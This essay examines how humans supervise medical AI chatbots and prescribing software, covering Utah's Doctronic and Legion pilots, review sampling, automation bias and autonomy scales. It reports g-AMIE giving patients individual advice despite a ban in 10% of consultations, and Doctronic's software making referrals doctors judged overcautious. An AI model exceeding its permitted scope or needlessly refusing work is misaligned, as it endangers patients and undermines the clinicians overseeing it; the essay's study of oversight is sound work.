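Case-by-case approval is the only one of the five forms of supervision that passes, and only when the reviewer has time to do it properly. Having a therapist watch the insomnia chatbot live would fail, because each message goes out unless the therapist intervenes. Requiring approval is sensible for prescriptions but awkward for therapy, where waiting for someone to approve every reply would make it hard for the patient to have a conversation.

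### Approval in advance

Google's g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history and leaves the diagnosis and plan to a doctor, shows how case-by-case approval can work in a diagnostic conversation. Vedadi and colleagues tested it on 60 invented cases, with actors as patients. A group of primary care doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories and, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give individual advice. Supervising doctors then reviewed the work of g-AMIE and both groups.

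The evaluators preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans, and they also rated its notes and patient messages highest overall after the doctors had reviewed them. The doctors reviewed a case in less time than a complete text consultation had taken in earlier research. The ratings probably overstate g-AMIE's advantage, because doctors do not normally question a patient while withholding their opinion.

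G-AMIE kept to the ban on individual advice in 90% of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the primary care doctors. In the other 10%, it gave patients advice that no doctor had seen, usually once per consultation. At 10,000 conversations a day, about 1,000 patients would receive such advice. Sending nothing to the pharmacy until a doctor releases it is a more dependable safeguard than relying on a language model to detect when it is giving advice.

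Reviewers also depend on what the chatbot asked. G-AMIE covered all the warning symptoms in 64.2% of consultations, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups, but this still left the supervising doctor with an incomplete history in about a third of cases. A missing question is harder to spot in a summary than a wrong conclusion, so the reviewer's screen should list what the chatbot did not ask as well as what it found.

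### Reading the messages afterwards

During a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them and contacted participants when necessary. A summary of the results might understate this supervision. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to Therabot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. The participants had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

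They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions in four weeks, or about one for every four users. At that rate, a service with 10,000 similar users would need about 94 interventions a day.

Staff in the trial reviewed every conversation after the chatbot had replied, and were ready to act on what they read. Their review could limit the harm from a bad reply, but could not keep the patient from reading it. Because the trial tested the chatbot and its staff together, its good results on symptoms are weak evidence for a chatbot whose conversations nobody reviews.

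Live supervision would have removed the delay between a message and its correction. However, a therapist who watches one session at a time saves no working hours compared with giving the therapy. Watching several sessions at once does save hours, but the therapist can then miss a remark about suicide in one session while reading another.

On-call response avoids that cost by relying on the chatbot to detect when a person is needed. A second prescription pilot in Utah, run by the company Legion, covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the pilot's "hard stops": the software must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. A request for a person is easy to detect, but detecting the other conditions depends on what the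 patient discloses.

### What happened to the Utah pilot

Doctronic's pilot, the model for Example C, was meant to move through three phases of supervision as cases accumulated, under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion's phases follow the same pattern.

| Phase | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | The same for 250 requests, with agreement above 98% |
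| 2 | For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards | The same for the next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% |
| 3 | Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a random sample each month |

Referrals to a doctor continue in every phase. Doctronic must report monthly how often doctors agree with the software, but the agreement it operates under sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase.

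The service went live in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analysis put the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" where doctors and the software had disagreed. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

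The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and asked for a suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, arguing that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. That argument applies only to phase 1.

Utah published five months of results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious, but the state welcomed that caution in such a new system.

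Doctronic has since advertised 97% agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that when the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That is a more generous test than agreement with the first doctor. Neither 91% nor 97% would satisfy Legion's rule if the state applied it to Doctronic.

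But the same figures suggest that Legion's rule may require more agreement than doctors have with each other. The second doctor overruled the first in about 6% of the recommended renewals, so the two would have agreed on 94% at most. A 98% pass mark could then reward reviewers who go along with the software.

The results also depend on what the reviewing doctors could see, because they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites a JAMA Internal Medicine commentary by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on its list, including levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. A doctor reviewing only the chatbot's record would not see any test results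 that the chatbot lacked.

By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in May. The two percentages may measure different things, since requests from patients who give up or fail the identity check never reach a recommendation.

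In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If all 13 were completed renewals, they make up more than 2% of the completed total. The state is now checking the company's results with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

Supervision has relaxed more slowly than the company expected. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. One reason may be how cases are counted. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, whereas Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has nine groups, so by Nonalgorithmic's count doctors would have to approve up to 2,250 requests in advance.

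Accounts of phase 2 also differ. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that they review a 10% sample.

The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026, and it could be extended once. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running under such an agreement on 1 December, so the state has presumably extended it. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that Utah would also expand the approach with new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

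### The cost of reading everything

At the pilot's size, full review takes little time. If a doctor spends six minutes on each request, 2,317 requests take 232 hours, or less than an hour a day over nine months. Growth creates the pressure to relax supervision. Doctronic's co-founder told Perrone that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today, which they could not do while reading every conversation.

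Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day. If a reviewer needs six minutes per conversation, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a 5% random sample, or 500 conversations, takes 50 hours, a little over six shifts.

Suppose one conversation in 2,000 contains a serious error, so that five occur each day. Each error has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or 77%. On a typical day, then, the reviewers read 500 conversations and find no serious errors, even though five patients have received a dangerous answer.

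| Supervision | Staff hours a day | Chance of reading at least one of the five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10% random sample | 100 | 41% |
| 5% random sample | 50 | 23% |
| Overall results only | Few | 0%, unless someone complains or comes to harm |

These figures assume that every conversation is equally likely to contain an error and, optimistically, that reviewers recognise every error they read. A service can do better by reviewing the conversations that look most dangerous. If an automatic filter had a 50% chance of placing each error in the reviewed 5%, the chance of reading at least one error would rise from 23% to 97% with the same 50 hours of review. Reviewers would still need to read some randomly chosen conversations, because a filter cannot reveal the kinds of error it misses.

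Sampling is more useful for measuring errors than for protecting patients. Over a month, the 5% sample would include seven or eight of about 150 serious errors, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate but does not help the other 142 or so patients. A small service's sample would be too small even for that estimate. If Doctronic kept completing fewer than 70 renewals a month, its phase 3 sample would be seven cases at most.

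On-call response can cost more than sampling. Doctronic's service referred 28% of requests to doctors in its first five months. At that rate, a service with 10,000 requests a day would refer 2,800 cases, which would fill 35 eight-hour shifts at six minutes each. Doctronic's founders have told Fierce Healthcare that they can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. That would lower the cost, but the record that justified less supervision would then come from an earlier version of the system.

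### Evidence for relaxing supervision

The phases in Utah advance after a set number of cases, but even 1,250 cases are few for detecting rare errors. When reviewers find no serious errors, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at three divided by the number of cases, with 95% confidence. After 250 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83. After 1,250, it could be about one in 417, or about 24 serious errors a day in a service with 10,000 daily conversations.

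Ruling out a rate worse than one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean cases. Reading them would take 600 hours, which is less than the large service would spend on one day of full review. Doctronic, at its 2026 pace, would need about two years to receive that many requests. A small service is therefore unlikely to prove itself safe enough for sampling, but it has little need to sample because reading every case takes so little time.

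Serious errors need a separate count because an agreement rate gives a trivial disagreement the same weight as a fatal drug interaction. Legion could pass with up to four disagreements in its first 250 requests, even if one of them would have killed the patient. A better standard would require a high agreement rate, no serious errors, and an investigation of every disagreement.

Reviewers should also make their own decision before they see the software's, at least in part of the sample. Otherwise automation bias could raise the agreement rate without making anyone safer. Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the reviewers. Doctronic's own doctors produced the figures in the May results, although the state had begun an independent review.

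The evidence for reducing supervision has to match the form of supervision being removed. Before a therapist moves from watching the insomnia chatbot live to being on call, the service should know how often the chatbot recognises danger without help and how long the therapist takes to answer. How often patients like its replies is irrelevant to that decision. Before a service moves from full review to sampling, it should show that something else, such as pharmacists' queries, reveals errors in time to correct them.

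Permission should widen one kind of case at a time, because a good average can hide poor results in one category. Counting 250 requests in each group of medicines is better than counting 250 patients overall, because safe renewals of hay fever tablets don't show that renewals of blood thinners are safe.

In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed treating some drugs separately, after criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards:

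- Flecainide, which controls irregular heartbeats, would leave the list, and so would similar drugs.
- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the chatbot would ask about bleeding before each refill and refer any positive answer to a doctor. Patients would see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.
- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor after 60 days and then every quarter.
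- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

This approach matches supervision to the harm a mistake could do, which a single phase for the whole service cannot do. The office also considered the risks of too much supervision, noting that patients who run out of medicine can also be harmed. It stopped short of requiring access to a full health record.

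### Reasons to move back

Moving back should take less evidence than moving forward, because patients are exposed to the errors while reviewers wait for statistical certainty. Suppose serious errors in the large service rose overnight from five a day to 20. The 5% sample, which would contain one or two errors in a normal week, would now contain about seven. If a reviewer waited the full week for a convincing case, 140 patients would be affected in the meantime.

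A single serious error should therefore restore individual approval for that type of case while someone investigates. If the chatbot wrongly renewed a blood thinner, a doctor would again have to review every blood thinner renewal, but antihistamine renewals would continue as before.

Some changes to a system should trigger heavier supervision before any error appears. A new language model, a looser threshold for approval or an addition to the drug list makes earlier cases weaker evidence that the system is safe. Michelle Mello of Stanford University, cited by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that its system is safe and effective. Each new class of drug should begin in phase 1.

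Human supervisors can also fail. If reviewers fall behind, or the doctor on call takes an hour to answer when the service promised ten minutes, the chatbot should lose permissions even if its own performance has not changed. The controls that Liu and Liu propose for suspending actions would cover both cases.

Utah's arrangements set clearer conditions for moving a pilot to its next phase than for moving it back. The Department of Commerce's summary of Legion's pilot gives percentages for moving forward but none for going back. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and demand a plan if the company breaks its obligations, but it sets no error rate at which phase 3 would revert to phase 1. Officials may hesitate to shut down the whole service over a few doubtful renewals.

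Returning to closer supervision also requires more reviewers. A service with 10,000 conversations a day that went from reviewing a 5% sample back to reviewing every conversation would need 125 reviewer shifts the next day instead of six or seven. If it no longer employs enough reviewers, it has to turn most of its patients away until it can find more.

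## Whether people can carry out that supervision

Having enough reviewers on duty helps only if they notice what goes wrong. The middle tiers of most autonomy scales assume that a person will make up for the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested that assumption with drivers, doctors and members of the public, and it holds up poorly in all three groups, though for different reasons.

### Drivers at Level 2

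In May 2016 a Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, had been steering for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In 2018 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California. That driver, who also died, did not brake or steer, and the NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

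Fatal crashes are a biased sample, since investigators never hear about drivers who prevent a crash. But the same problem appears in a much larger set of several hundred Tesla crashes, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration finished reviewing in April 2024. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to brake, and in 19 of those it had been visible for at least ten.

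Observational studies show that drivers' attention slips on ordinary trips. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, drivers using a Level 2 feature were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone. In a separate MIT study of Tesla drivers on motorways, 22% of glances down or towards the centre console lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 65 miles an hour to travel about 58 metres.

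Carmakers have added sensors and cameras to remind drivers to pay attention. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings. They learned to respond before a warning escalated, and did other things between warnings. This doesn't prove that Level 2 features cause more crashes overall, but the IIHS has found little evidence that they prevent any, even though the driver and the system are meant to cover for each other.

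A therapist who watches the insomnia chatbot live has less reason to stay alert than a Level 2 driver. The therapist won't be hurt if the session goes wrong, and a camera can't be used to check whether someone reading a transcript is taking it in. Mistakes may also be rare. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a serious error and each takes six minutes to read, a full-time reviewer will encounter one about every 25 working days.

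### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from automation complacency, in which someone wrongly assumes a system is running smoothly and stops checking it, as the drivers did. A doctor who must approve every recommendation pays at least some attention to each, so automation bias is the greater danger.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this with a language model in a randomised trial in Lahore, Pakistan, described in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026). The 44 physicians first took a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. Half of the physicians saw only accurate suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

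One case involved a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that affects the connection between nerves and muscles. The planted suggestion was ALS, which is fatal, and it cited a muscle test that wasn't in the case notes. A physician could have caught the error just by comparing the suggestion with the notes.

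The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given accurate advice. These averages include three cases in which both groups received accurate advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. Everyone took the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped, but flawed advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken it.

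An older study found a drop of similar size with AI that was not a language model. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Bihorac reports that highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the software had used did little to help.

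Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

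| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The figures are hard to apply to practice because the study used no real AI product and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The frequent errors might have put the radiologists on their guard, in which case they would do worse with a system that rarely fails. But they may also have taken less care than they would with a real patient.

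Reviewers also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This matters for the Utah prescription pilot, where a doctor may see only what the software gathered. A service also can't rely on its staff to report that the software has misled them. In a 2023 crossover study that Janhonen and colleagues cite, nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were linked to its misleading effect, yet the clinicians denied being misled.

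### The effect of showing sources

One remedy is to show reviewers the evidence behind each recommendation. The FDA's exemption for decision support software depends on something similar, and in June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy calling for standards on how such software attributes its evidence.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested the idea with CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

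The sources helped physicians accept good advice. When a physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did.

But the sources also made bad advice more persuasive. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that had support may have been harder to refute anyway. Still, a doctor clearing a queue of approvals would probably do worse, because these physicians had just committed to an answer and had to read the sources closely to rate them.

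### Whether the pair does better than the model

Supervision also assumes that a doctor and a model together will do better than the model alone. Goh and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2024, giving 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

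Most physicians in 2024 had little practice with chatbots, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Later trials, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), have found clearer benefits for doctors. In a 2025 trial, also by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether its assessment came before the doctor's or after. Neither trial showed that doctors using the model reliably did better than the model alone.

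A larger study used a much stronger model and cases based on real consultations. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US physicians written questions like those general doctors send to specialists. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, and the physicians who used it gained more. The assisted physicians still scored below the best models alone.

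The physicians often left out good advice, so automation bias does not explain that gap. In the cases where they used the model, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and many of its appropriate recommendations never reached their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's answers to their prompts. So the physicians knew things the model had missed, but they lost more by ignoring what it got right than they gained from that knowledge.

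Across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested, more than 80% of the errors that could cause severe harm were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to spot.

The dermatology study allows a more exact count of what the physicians' judgement added. The table rearranges the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues report.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
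| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA alone was right 644 times (87.5%), while the physicians who had seen its answers were right 608 times (82.6%). They corrected 31 of its 92 errors but were wrong 67 times when CORA was right, mostly because they stuck with their own first choice. The physicians thus trusted CORA too much in some cases and too little in others.

These totals count all errors equally. If the 31 errors that the physicians caught were missed melanomas and the 67 that they added involved mild rashes, the review would be worthwhile. An average score can't rule that out, and rare, severe errors are the main reason for keeping a supervisor. Wu and colleagues weighted errors by severity, and the assisted physicians still scored below the best models. But those physicians were writing their own plans with a model's help. Few trials have tested the different job of deciding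 whether to release a plan that a model has already written.

Most of this research also uses written cases in which someone has already gathered the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested software that made spoken suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It, too, reports a sign of overreliance.

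### Losing the skill to supervise

A supervisor has to be able to do the work without the machine, at least well enough to recognise a bad result. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that this ability can fade quickly. Four centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The study compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

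Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of these patients (145 of 648), down from 28.4% (226 of 795). The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point out growths.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier in the later period, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Three months is too short to show whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears once doctors notice it. Spotting a polyp on a moving image also differs greatly from judging whether a patient's remark about sleep hints at suicide.

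If conversational skills decline in a similar way, the effect would be greatest in the on-call tiers. A therapist who spends each day waiting for the insomnia chatbot to ask for help would conduct fewer ordinary sessions, and would then have to take over the hardest ones. Reviewers could keep some unaided work in their schedule, as airline pilots practise flying by hand, but that would take up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

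### People who use a chatbot on their own

Only the user can catch the home chatbot's mistakes. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran the best-known test of how well users do this. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group whose members used their usual methods, such as a search engine.

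The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The models scored 94.9% when given the whole scenario at once. In a conversation, the user has to supply the relevant facts, and many users described only part of the scenario. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations. Users then had to pick it out from the other suggestions, and about half of those who had been given a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. Testing the model alone measures neither of these steps. Improving its medical knowledge would barely help, since it already identified a relevant condition nearly every time when given the full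 scenario.

The study has drawn heavy criticism. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler argue that it tested people passing on someone else's symptoms. In their example, the scenario described the worst headache of the patient's life, but the participant typed that it was a bad headache. They say someone actually in that much pain would have told the chatbot so. Their argument appears in a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which he published in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026).

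They have a point about the first step. Real patients know how their own pain feels, but they may not know which details a doctor would want. The criticism does not explain the second loss, in which users had the right answer in front of them and did not use it. Real patients might read more carefully because they have more at stake, or less carefully because they are frightened.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite better results from AMIE, the Google system on which g-AMIE builds. Expert physicians rated it favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for human doctors. But the patients in that study were actors, so they were also describing someone else's symptoms. AMIE more likely did better because Google designed it to take a history by asking questions, while general-purpose chatbots of that generation tended to answer whatever the user had typed.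 If so, the home chatbot's makers could recover some of what it loses by having it ask about the pain before offering an opinion. They would still need to test it with people, because the change would hardly affect its exam results.

### The 2026 dispute over the doctor's role

Evidence of this kind led Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla to ask, in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, whether autonomous AI will provide better care than doctors with AI. They answered that it probably will for some tasks, and predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

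According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay's main evidence on supervision is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved people's results where they outperformed it, but where AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay blames deskilling and "algorithm aversion", a tendency, strongest among experts, to override a program even after learning that it is more accurate.

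The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that some recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, for example in cases with atypical features. Two of the authors also stand to gain financially. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion column, adds that Emanuel is a partner in a venture capital firm. The authors' opponents include the American Medical Association, which represents the doctors whose role is in question.

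In his first response, *On Straw Men and Doormen*, Wachter agrees that AI often outperforms doctors when someone has already assembled the facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. He objects with the story of a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door and learns too late that he also hailed taxis, watched for trouble and greeted the guests. Doctors, too, may do work that nobody will notice until it stops. Wachter has since written that he expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases, but that patients will still value what doctors offer beyond diagnosing and choosing a treatment.

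Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, doctors' mistakes kill people. They cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and a study, led by Zeltzer, of 461 patient visits. Software questioned the patients online and recommended treatment, and doctors who could see its recommendations made worse ones of their own. The study is stronger evidence than written cases because the patients were real, but it compared recommendations, not what happened to the patients afterwards. The doctors also may not have read the software's advice. Many physicians in Wu and colleagues' study ignored a model that was available to them.

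Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution for a related reason. In medicine's decades of attempts to measure and improve quality, hospitals have often raised their scores without making patients much healthier, and a diagnostic score is another such measure. A trial would settle the matter if it randomly assigned patients to the same system with or without a doctor's review and counted deaths, complications and missed diagnoses. It would also need to record which errors the reviewers caught and which they added. No trial has yet done this for a chatbot that treats patients.

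Until one does, the answer may vary from task to task. Review probably helps where doctors are still better than the software or have information that it lacks, such as a laboratory result or the sight of the patient's face. It may do harm where the software is clearly better and the doctor has the same information. The AMA's position does not depend on such comparisons. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) lists five enduring responsibilities, including clinical judgement, and holds that patients will rely on doctors for accountability that technology cannot provide alone. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. His question is about what patients want, and many patients already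 ask a chatbot first.

The JAMA article treats the risk of deskilling as another reason to expect AI alone to pull ahead, while the AMA treats it as a reason to train doctors to keep the independent expertise that oversight requires.

### Who should answer for the decision

Someone could accept every figure in the JAMA essay and still want a doctor to be responsible, which is roughly the position Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman take in Annals of Internal Medicine. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records. But they argue that deciding what to do next is different, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Good care may depart from the guidelines when a patient has several illnesses or unusual priorities, and someone has to answer for that. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore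 to AI* (2026) quotes them as defining the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty".

They say this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves prescriptions too fast to think about them has a stake, since the patient can sue, but is not reasoning about the decision. Janhonen and colleagues call this "decision substitution". They argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in the time available, the software has made the decision, even if its vendor calls it decision support.

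If software has been right the last 20 times, a doctor learns to trust it, but the doctor is the one who gets sued when it goes wrong. Michelle Mello of Stanford described this problem to Wachter, who recounts it in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). Blaming the doctor in that situation is hard to defend. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build, study or use medical AI and found that systems sold as autonomous work under near-total human oversight, so this kind of supervision is the usual arrangement today.

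In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator who was supposed to be monitoring it from the driver's seat was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

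Accountability can instead rest with whoever designs the supervision, as it does with Doctronic in Utah. An accountable company has a reason to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes, and to replace them if something else works better. Wu and colleagues found that a second AI model could reduce the potential harm in another model's plans if the final reviewer was strong, and that combining models from different companies worked better than having one company's models check themselves. A patient cannot sue a second model or ask it to justify its approval, so the company would still have to answer for both models.

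## Whether one ranked scale is the right form

An autonomy level gives a supervisor a job, whether or not the supervisor can do it well. Hospitals, companies and governments still have reasons to want levels, and the argument for using them has four steps:

1. A system has one level.
2. The level settles who is responsible for each part of the work.
3. That responsibility determines what supervision the system needs.
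4. The level can therefore guide how people design, buy and regulate the system.

### The case for levels

SAE International says its driving levels are meant to clarify what the driver has to do, help lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers, give engineers a framework for technical requirements, and save time as a shorthand.

A clinic choosing between two insomnia chatbots has to know whether a therapist must watch every session or only has to respond when called, because the answer affects how many therapists it employs. If both makers used the same scale, the clinic could learn this from a single digit. The therapists would also know their duties before anything went wrong.

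Levels allow finer rules than a division into assistive and autonomous software. Shujaat argues that oversight of dental AI should increase with the authority that dentists delegate to it. The critical step on Shujaat's scale is Level 3, where software moves from advising to carrying out delegated work. A regulator could require much stronger evidence for software at Level 3 and above, and apply lighter rules to software that only marks possible cavities on an X-ray.

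### Several levels in one conversation

The first step of the argument more or less holds in a car, where the driver uses one feature after another. When the driver switches from motorway assistance to automated parking, the change in their role is fairly clear.

A chatbot takes every kind of request through the same text box. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot what their blood pressure tablets do, then whether the tablets could explain their dizziness, and then for an appointment. On the scale proposed by Liu and Liu, the chatbot is at A0 when it explains the tablets and A1 when it advises on the dizziness. It is at A3 if it books the appointment without anyone's approval. It could do all three in one reply, and the patient would see no sign on the screen that the level had changed.

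Liu and Liu avoid the problem by assigning a level to each task in the workflow. This is more accurate, but it gives the clinic a list of levels instead of one. Labelling the product with its highest level would be simpler, but a chatbot that mostly answers questions and occasionally books appointments would then share a label with one that renews prescriptions all day.

### What the level leaves out

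The second step treats a role as if it were a legal responsibility. SAE International notes that its levels assign technical roles in operating a vehicle, not legal ones. Level 3 specifies who takes over when the system fails, but courts and legislatures decide who pays for a crash.

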